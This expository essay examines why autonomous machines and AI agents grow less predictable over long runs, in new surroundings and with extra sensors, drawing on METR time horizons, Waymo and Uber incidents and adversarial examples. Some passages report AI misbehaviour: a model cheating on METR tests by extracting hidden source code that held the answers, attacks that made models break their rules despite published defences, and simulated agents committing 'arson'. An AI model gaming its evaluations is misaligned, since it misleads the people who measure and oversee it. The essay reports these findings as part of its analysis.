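A long run can be hard to predict even if the machine makes no errors. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting points lead to very different results because the gap between them grows exponentially. If the initial uncertainty is *δ* and it grows at a rate *λ*, after a time *t* it is about *δ*e^(*λt*). A forecaster who can tolerate an uncertainty of *Δ* can predict the system for a time of about (1/*λ*) × ln(*Δ*/*δ*), called the prediction horizon. Better measurements reduce *δ*, but the horizon grows very slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *δ*.

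When the robot crosses a crowded market, each pedestrian it dodges affects which pedestrian it meets next. If this doubles the uncertainty about its position every minute, a dispatcher who knows its starting position to within a centimetre can predict where it will be, to within a metre, for about 6.6 minutes. Knowing the starting position to within a millimetre extends this to about ten minutes, and each further tenfold improvement adds only another 3.3 minutes. To predict its position for a full hour, she would need to know the starting position to within a thousandth of the width of a proton.

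In some machines, though, small differences shrink. A robot that follows a painted line, for example, keeps correcting its position. Even in the market, the uncertainty about the robot's position stops growing once it could be anywhere in the market, and the dispatcher may still be confident that it will come out at the far end. Averages can also stay predictable. A meteorologist cannot forecast the weather for a particular day next January, but still knows that it will probably be colder than in July.

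### Changes during service

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, traced the failure to software in the battery's weapons control computer. The software's tracking calculation became less accurate the longer it ran, and the battery had by then been running continuously for more than 100 hours.

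The computer counted time in tenths of a second. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer cut the number off after a fixed number of digits. This lost about a ten-millionth of a second at every tick. After a hundred hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the clock was wrong by about a third of a second. The computer used this clock to predict where a fast missile would appear next, and Johnston (2020), in *Case Study*, gives the resulting error as 687 metres. The radar looked in the wrong part of the sky, and the system dismissed the Scud as a false track.

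The longer run made failure more likely, but an engineer who knew about the fault could have predicted its effect at any hour, since the error grew by about seven metres an hour. The people running the battery did not have the same information. Users had received a warning about "very long" running times, but it did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. The Army had finished a software correction by 16 February, but it had not reached Dhahran. According to GAO, nobody had expected the Patriot to operate continuously for long periods, and it had never defended against a Scud before the war.

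Other changes build up similarly. A program that doesn't release memory it no longer needs may eventually run out, and an AI agent may save a mistaken note and rely on it for days. Machines that keep learning can change in ways that are much harder to calculate.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "bursting", a problem in early adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. While conditions are steady, the controller's inputs vary too little for it to estimate those settings correctly, so they slowly drift. Eventually the machine starts to oscillate. The oscillation gives the controller the information it needs to correct its settings, and the machine becomes stable again. An operator would see a machine that had worked for a long time misbehave and then recover for no apparent reason. Williams and Yampolskiy say that designers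 had no way to predict this because it happened only when the controller was running real equipment.

The way people work also changes during a long period of service. Williams and Yampolskiy discuss "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures as they find more efficient ways to work. A good safety record can encourage this drift and leave staff unprepared for an emergency.

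### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, has produced the best-known measurements of how AI agents perform on longer tasks. An agent here is a language model that can use tools and work through a task in many steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model is expected to complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

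METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks, it estimates the time instead. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time increases. The 50% and 80% horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those chances of success.

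A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could predict most of the outcomes.

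Tests no longer measure recent models' horizons reliably. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

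Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes. If METR discards them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust.

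METR has since revised its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

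### The half-life model

If longer tasks only give an agent more chances to fail, its success rate should follow the formula for independent errors. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this formula fitted METR's early results roughly as well as METR's own curve. His model assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. Each agent therefore has a half-life, which is its 50% time horizon.

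Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon, the length of task the agent completes 80% of the time, should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

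Ord thought such a pattern would suggest that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. His first comparison roughly fit the pattern. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15 minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, did not fit the half-life model. Its 50% horizon on METR's original set of tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes under that model. The measured value was 27 minutes. Claude was therefore much less reliable on fairly short tasks than its success on long ones would suggest.

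Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted METR's type of curve to newer data. The ratio between the two horizons depends only on the curve's steepness. For nine of the ten leading models tested on METR's expanded set of tasks, the fits imply an 80% horizon no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 on the original set, they imply about 27% and 29%. These ratios are all below the predicted 32%, though Claude Opus 4.5 is an extreme case, at 9%.

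### Why the prediction failed

Chance may explain part of the gap. A comment in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, an online discussion of the Opus 4.5 result, argues that a much narrower gap would also fit within METR's margins of error. Another comment there points out that the model did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours, a pattern that no curve falling steadily with task length can describe well.

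Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems. In that range, a slight change in a model's success rate can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon, measured at 27 minutes, is near the top of the range.

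In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord himself withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate in favour of a declining one. He relied on an analysis that fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra number, *k*, for how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. The estimates of *k* were around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans.

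With *k* at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes implies an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. That is much closer to 27 minutes than the original prediction of 93, but still too high. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k*, which would have explained the gap, and was puzzled when its estimated *k* was similar to that of other models.

A falling curve of this kind could mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. It could also arise because some tasks are harder than others, a possibility Ord raised in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of ten minutes and the other half ten hours. The hazard is constant within every task, yet overall success falls from 100% to 74% over the first ten minutes of task length and only from 47% to 46.5% between 60 and 70 minutes. By then the agent has failed nearly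 all the hard tasks, so almost all the remaining successes come from the easy ones. This mixture would have an 80% horizon only about a sixth as long as its 50% horizon.

Zhao proves that METR's usual curves cannot distinguish these explanations, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task to do so. If the hazard is constant, the chance of completing a task in both of two separate runs equals the chance of completing one task twice as long. If the hazard falls during a task, the equivalent single task is more than twice as long, because failure is less likely in its later minutes. If the hazard rises, the equivalent task is less than twice as long.

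None of Zhao's main analyses found clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the leading models on the original set of tasks, the typical estimate was that succeeding twice at a task was as likely as succeeding once at a task only about 1.3 times as long, which suggests a rising hazard. On the expanded set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clearly rising hazard.

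Even a clear rise could have two explanations. Mistakes might compound as an agent works, as in the example of the robot near the kerb. Or a two-hour task might be more than twice as difficult for an agent as a one-hour task, from the first minute onwards. Zhao concludes that researchers would have to test agents on the same task cut to several lengths. Until they do, an hour of work without trouble does not give a supervisor good reason to relax.

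The uncertainty is greatest at the high success rates that many users need. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve implies, although both fit the data similarly well. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### A simulation lasting several days

METR's tasks are separate pieces of work with a clear end. Emergence, a start-up that develops AI agents, has instead run simulated societies in which agents spent days using tools, building up memories, governing themselves and dealing with one another. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, described the experiment in an interview with Mishra, a journalist at Verdict. The simulated worlds had the same starting conditions, rules, roles, personalities, tools and resources, and differed mainly in the language model that controlled the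 agents.

According to Nitta, worlds that looked similar at the beginning became radically different after several days. The study reports what it calls arson, social collapse and "self-termination". Nitta attributes the divergence to small differences that compound over time, and he argues that short tests miss this kind of risk.

The experiment supports his warning about short tests better than his explanation. Replacing one language model with another is not a small difference, and two models might behave differently from the first hour without anything compounding. To show that small differences grow, Emergence would need to run the same model several times from the same start and measure how far the worlds drift apart. Nitta calls the research early and accepts that prompts, memory and the design of the environment also matter. His company sells mathematically verified controls for AI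 agents, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### When systems repair their errors

The calculations for independent and compounding errors assume that mistakes remain uncorrected. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs 95% of them. One step in 2,000 then leaves a lasting error. The agent completes 100 steps without a lasting error about 95% of the time, compared with 37% without repairs. It completes 1,000 steps about 61% of the time.

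In METR's data, human success fell to about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, success would have fallen to about 0.4% on tasks eight times as long, at 12 hours, but Ord points out that it was still above 20%. He suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, though the figures also combine people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

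AI agents have improved quickly too. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. They attribute the increase mainly to models being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about an hour in early 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6's was about 12 hours, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. Any theory that long runs must fail because errors compound has to account for this progress.

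Repair can also make a system's outcome easier to predict but its route harder. A robot that looks for another way round each blocked street will arrive more often than one that turns back, but the dispatcher will find it harder to guess where it is.

It is less clear how far these gains extend beyond METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work. He says the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. In METR's November update, agents also did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America.

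One possible reason is that an agent can repair only the errors it notices. A coding agent can run its program and see it crash, but a delivery robot that leaves a parcel at the wrong door may get no sign of its mistake until the customer complains.

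## More varied surroundings and more sensors

A robot can end up in an unfamiliar situation through its own mistake, like the one that drifted towards the kerb, or because its owner sends it somewhere new. Extra sensors may help it cope in a new place, but they give its software more to interpret, including combinations of readings that nobody has tested.

### New places contain new kinds of situation

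A wider area usually contains things that the smaller one lacked, so a robot that works well in one half of a building may not work well in the other. It probably would if the other half held only more of the same corridors and doors.

The F-22 fighters whose computers failed at the international date line are a simple example. Pilots can fly for thousands of hours over the United States without crossing that line, so more flights there would not have revealed the problem. Suppose a hypothetical program stores east longitudes as positive numbers and west longitudes as negative ones, and subtracts one longitude from another to find how far an aircraft has moved. The subtraction gives the right answer on every flight that stays on one side of the date line. But when the aircraft crosses the line from 179° west to 179° east, it moves two degrees and the program calculates 358.

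Engineers call it "distribution shift" when the situations a system encounters in use differ from those in its design, training and testing. Some situations may be new, as when a robot trained in summer encounters snow, or familiar ones may just become more or less common. Suppose the city robot misjudges 1% of its encounters with children and 0.01% of those with adults. In an office district, where 1% of encounters are with children, it misjudges about 0.02% of all encounters. Near a school, where half are with children, it misjudges about 0.5%, which is about 25 times the rate, even though it encounters no new kinds of situations there.

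Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019) argue in *Autonomics* that developers cannot foresee all the conditions their machines will meet. Developers control little of the surroundings, new objects and events keep appearing, and the number of possible combinations grows. A machine that moves around also visits many places, each with its own unpredictable conditions. Even for a valet-parking robot, developers have to ask whether it would notice a child left in the car or a pet asleep underneath, and what it would do next.

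Scharre describes autonomous systems as brittle, because they may fail badly in situations outside the bounds of their programming, where a person would use common sense. This description fits hand-written rules better than learned software, which can often handle situations somewhat different from its training examples. But its developers may not know how different a situation has to be before the software fails.

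### The long tail

A city robot meets a few kinds of situations on nearly every trip and a great many others very rarely. Engineers call the rare kinds the long tail. There are so many of them that the robot may meet one quite often.

The wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, without knowing how many kinds remain unseen. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If the robot's owner classifies 10,000 trips by the most unusual thing that happened on each, and finds 200 kinds that came up exactly once, the chance that the next trip will bring a new kind is about 200/10,000, or 2%.

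Any one of the 10,000 trips could have come last. For 200 of them, the other 9,999 included no trip of the same kind.

With a 2% chance per trip, the robot has about a 64% chance of meeting at least one new kind in its next 50 trips. This chance falls as the list of known kinds grows, sometimes very slowly. Suppose there are 1,000 rare kinds, and each comes up on one trip in 100,000. Together they affect 1% of trips. After 10,000 trips, the robot will have met only about 95 of them, and the rest will still affect about 0.9% of trips. After 100,000 trips, about 370 kinds will remain unseen.

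The estimate doesn't predict what the new situation will be or whether the robot will handle it badly. It also depends on how finely the owner sorts her trips, since she could count every colour of umbrella as a separate kind. Most importantly, it works only if future trips resemble past ones. After 10,000 trips in the corridor, every kind of trip may have come up more than once, so the estimate would be zero and useless for the robot's first day outdoors.

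### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, now makes so many trips that its cars often meet rare situations. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by Fast Company, says Waymo provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. At that rate, an event that occurs on one ride in a million will happen about once every two weeks.

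In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus and wait while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses but drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With this method, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes wrongly calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved out of the way.

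School buses are a familiar part of the surroundings. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the cars safely handled thousands of encounters with them every week. The interaction between an old rule and a new prediction method was unforeseen, and it didn't require any change in the surroundings.

Waymo sent corrected software to all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to Government Technology, the Austin school district complained that five of the 19 violations it had recorded came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But the district had counted 23 violations by late January, and its spokesman told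 Blad that violations had continued after the December recall.

One of the later cases had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The request for help was meant as a safeguard, but it led to the violation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus.

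In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements may be true, because the number of incidents also depends on how many cars are on the road and how closely people watch them. A count alone therefore can't show whether the cars became worse.

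### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had prepared for a broken traffic light. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that replies came late, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

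A queue can grow quickly once questions arrive faster than people can answer them. If cars send 30 questions a minute and the remote team can answer 20, 600 questions will be waiting after an hour, and the next one will wait half an hour for an answer. At 15 questions a minute, hardly any would have to wait. Testing one car at one dark traffic signal would not reveal this problem, because the delay depends on how many signals fail together.

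During the San Francisco power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5.46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire (Mass Transit, *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*, 2026). Waymo suspended service at 6 p.m. According to GSMinfo, attendees at a later public hearing were told that Waymo's cars had stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day, and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand.

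Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo updated its whole fleet to cross dark junctions "more decisively", and promised better emergency procedures and new training for first responders. The software change should reduce questions, but it removes some human checks and may not help with other kinds of disruption. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were again caught in gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, after which Lurie called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies.

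### Floodwater and closed lanes

*Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into floodwater, which swept it into a creek. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and carried on. The road had a 40 mph speed limit, and Waymo found that on faster roads its cars might slow for such water without stopping. That same day, it restricted where and when the cars could drive if flooding was likely. By early May it was still developing a permanent fix.

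Motorway roadworks caused more persistent trouble. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones a total of six times. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

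Waymo changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when a car might be in one. It also improved its information about planned closures. Its cars began to return to motorways on 25 June. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the cars off its motorways in November as an "imminent hazard", after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters". The June correction evidently did not prevent further problems in construction zones, though the new encounters may have had different causes.

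In 2019, Harel and colleagues published a list of difficulties that future driverless cars would face, including flooding and poorly marked temporary diversions. People had therefore foreseen these kinds of situation, but not how a particular version of the software would respond, for instance by slowing for deep water and then driving into it.

These cases also show a weakness in the Good-Turing estimate, which treats trips as independent. Five of the six Phoenix incidents happened on one day, and so did all seven in the Bay Area. Machines with the same design tend to fail together, as Sparrow and colleagues warned, so a fleet may have weeks without a problem and then many failures within hours.

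### When somebody chooses the unfamiliar case

The estimate fails completely when someone deliberately looks for situations the machine handles badly. A situation that occurs by chance once in a million trips can occur on every trip if an opponent arranges it. Harel and colleagues list people's ability to search systematically for a system's weaknesses among the reasons surroundings are becoming less predictable.

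Finding a situation that an autonomous system handles badly may not require much skill. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco discovered that they could immobilise a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. This is extremely rare in ordinary traffic, so even millions of miles of normal driving would have given engineers almost no examples. The protesters could then repeat the trick on one car after another.

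### More readings to interpret

When a system has extra sensors to help it cope with unfamiliar surroundings, its software needs a rule for deciding between them when they disagree. Suppose a robot has a camera and a radar whose errors are independent, and each misses 1% of obstacles and gives a false alarm on 1% of clear stretches.

If the robot stops when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses 0.01% of obstacles but stops needlessly on about 2% of clear stretches. If it stops only when both sensors report one, needless stops fall to 0.01% and missed obstacles rise to about 2%. Either way, the second sensor nearly doubles one kind of error. With a third sensor of the same quality and a majority vote, both kinds fall to about 0.03%. That calculation holds only if the sensors' errors are independent, but heavy rain may blind several sensors at once.

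Testers also have more combinations to cover. Suppose they measure quantities such as brightness, distance and rainfall, and divide the range of each into ten parts. Two quantities give 100 combinations, and each further quantity multiplies that number by ten.

| Quantities measured | Cells in the grid | Largest share that 1,000 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 100 | 100% |
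| 3 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

As the number of measured quantities grows, any practical set of examples covers almost none of their possible combinations, a problem mathematicians call the curse of dimensionality. New situations also become more likely to be unusual in at least one respect. If a machine takes 100 independent readings, and each is within its normal range 95% of the time, all 100 will be within range at once only about 0.6% of the time.

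Real sensor readings depend on one another, which makes the problem less severe than the size of the grid would imply. It almost never snows on a hot day, and neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar colours. Most cells in the grid therefore never occur, and a learning program can do well with examples from the small fraction that do. The risk comes from combinations that can occur but were missing from the examples.

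### The Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety operator behind the wheel. It had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. The software then repeatedly reclassified her.

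| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other object | Switching between stationary and travelling along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the lane to the left |
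| 1.5 | Other object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The changes mattered because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. A program needs at least two positions to calculate a speed. If a person is 4 metres to the left of the car's path, and 3.86 metres to the left a tenth of a second later, she is approaching it at 1.4 metres a second. Without the first position, the program can't detect that she is moving. So each time the label changed, Uber's software predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When the label stayed the same for long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane like traffic, instead of crossing in front of the car.

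Uber's automated test car never classified the woman it killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that Uber's design had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. People often cross this way in cities, so the problem was in the designers' assumptions, and better sensors would not have fixed it. A simpler program that tracked her position without classifying her might have detected sooner that she was heading for the car's lane.

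Other decisions contributed to her death. The software identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then waited a second before responding, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety operator was looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay.

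### Tiny changes that alter a classification

A change too small for a person to notice can turn a familiar input into one that produces a wrong answer. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. They exist partly because a picture contains a very large number of values, so many tiny changes can add up.

Suppose a program scores a picture by adding up a million brightness values, each counting for or against the label "stop sign". If every value changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 10. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change lowers the score, it falls by 10,000. The two altered pictures may look equally normal to a person. Neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but they often respond to small changes in a similar way, so tests with random noise may not reveal the weakness.

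Image classifiers have become more robust to attacks, but not fully robust. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a classifier that correctly labelled about 74% of small photographs altered by a standard set of attacks. This was a record at the time, but the best classifiers labelled nearly all unaltered photographs correctly. The researchers estimated that bigger models and more data would eventually raise robustness to about 90%. Some of the altered photographs also fooled people, so part of the remaining gap may not be due to flaws in the classifiers.

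Language models have a comparable problem with text that an attacker has chosen. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompts meant to make a model break its rules or follow an outsider's instructions. They adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, because they had tested weaker ones. Even without an attacker, ordinary blur and typing errors changed many answers in Wan and Wang's 2026 experiments.

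A moving machine is harder to attack. A sticker on a road sign must work from many angles and distances, and in different light. It also doesn't affect a lidar's measurement of how far away the sign is.

### When another sensor helps

A second type of sensor can make a machine more reliable by letting it distinguish situations that the first sensor can't. Suppose the corridor robot's distance sensor gives the same reading for a closed door and for a person. The robot should wait for the door to open, but go round the person. If the two are equally common, any fixed response to that reading will be wrong at least half the time, however good the software is. With a camera that distinguishes them correctly 95% of the time, the robot makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

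In principle, an extra sensor can't make the best possible rule worse, because the software could ignore it, but engineers have to find that rule from a limited number of examples. Suppose someone happened to prop the fire door open on every sunny day while the robot was training. The robot might learn to use sunlight as a sign that the way is clear, and then drive into the door on the first sunny day when it is shut.

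A new sensor is most likely to help when the machine has been failing because it could not tell apart situations that call for different actions. It helps more if engineers know what the new readings mean, if they have examples from the conditions the machine will face, and if the new sensor does not fail at the same times as the old ones. Waymo's better information on planned closures is this kind of addition, because it can show whether a ramp is open before a car arrives.

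The complexity that sensors add is more likely to outweigh their benefit when the machine already has the information it needs but misuses it. The car in San Antonio had detected the flood, and Uber's test car had detected Herzberg in time to brake. Harel and colleagues also doubt that engineers can make autonomous systems trustworthy merely by adding sensors, but their reason is that the systems are becoming more complex and more critical, and will meet conditions that nobody can predict during development. Extra readings can also do harm when engineers have too few examples to learn how the new readings relate to the old ones, or have not tested what happens when the two conflict.

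Some of a machine's surroundings are hidden from every sensor it carries. On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked car, and a Waymo taxi hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that, according to Waymo, the taxi detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Using its own model, the company estimated that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Fast detection may well have made the injury less severe, but the taxi could not have detected her before she emerged.

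## More complex decisions and a wider range of actions

A machine that perceives its surroundings correctly still has to choose what to do. The Waymo car in San Antonio detected the flood but still drove into it. A machine's decisions become harder to predict as they grow more complex, and a bad decision can do more harm when the machine has a wider range of actions.

### Why nobody can list the stops

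Scharre says it is hard to build a self-driving car for a crowded city because nobody can specify beforehand exactly when it must stop, go, turn left or right. The car has to decide this from the conditions it meets. Its owner can therefore predict less of what it will do, as is true for the owner of the city robot.

Passengers can still predict a good deal about a trip without knowing its details, for example if the car never enters a junction against a red light. They need a car that does its task acceptably, but "acceptably" can be hard to define. Sifakis points out that chess and football have fixed, well-understood rules, whereas traffic rules change and are hard to state formally. Designers of a chess program can check whether a move is legal, but designers of a car also have to decide whether it may cross a solid line to get past a broken-down lorry.

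More complex decisions usually require more software, and more software contains more mistakes. Scharre cites estimates of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code across the industry, and 0.1 to 0.5 where teams test rigorously. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even the lower range implies between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the known errors in the space shuttle's software to zero, but that software had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre considers the same labour-intensive process unfeasible for millions. The error estimates are for hand-written code, and many of the errors may be harmless.

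Complexity also makes a machine harder for its operators to understand. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its airspeed sensors had frozen, a rare but not serious fault, and the autopilot had disengaged. Within eleven seconds the pilots recognized that they had lost the airspeed readings, and the aircraft was flying normally. They then repeatedly misunderstood what it was doing and put it into a stall. Scharre attributes this partly to poor displays and opaque automation, and thinks a simpler aircraft would probably not have confused them as this one did. The pilots also made serious errors of their own, so the crash is not clear evidence about the effect of complexity alone.

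Neural networks are hard to predict by imagining oneself in their position, which is how people often predict one another. Scharre describes a 2015 study of networks that generally recognised objects about as well as people do. When shown pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. A supervisor could not have predicted these answers by asking herself what she would see in the pictures, though newer networks may not make this particular mistake.

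### Predicting the winner but not the moves

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge pointed out that an author cannot realistically write a character far more intelligent than himself, because he would have to work out what that character would do. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this into an argument about prediction. If a weak chess player could predict every move a champion would make, she could play like a champion by making those moves herself. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict every move, but she can confidently predict that the champion will beat her.

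As the skill gap between two chess players widens, the result becomes easier to predict, while the weaker player generally finds the stronger player's moves harder to guess. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The expected score is 0.91 for a lead of 400 points and 0.99 for a lead of 800. Even an observer who can guess each move with 90% accuracy has only about one chance in 38,000 of guessing 100 in a row.

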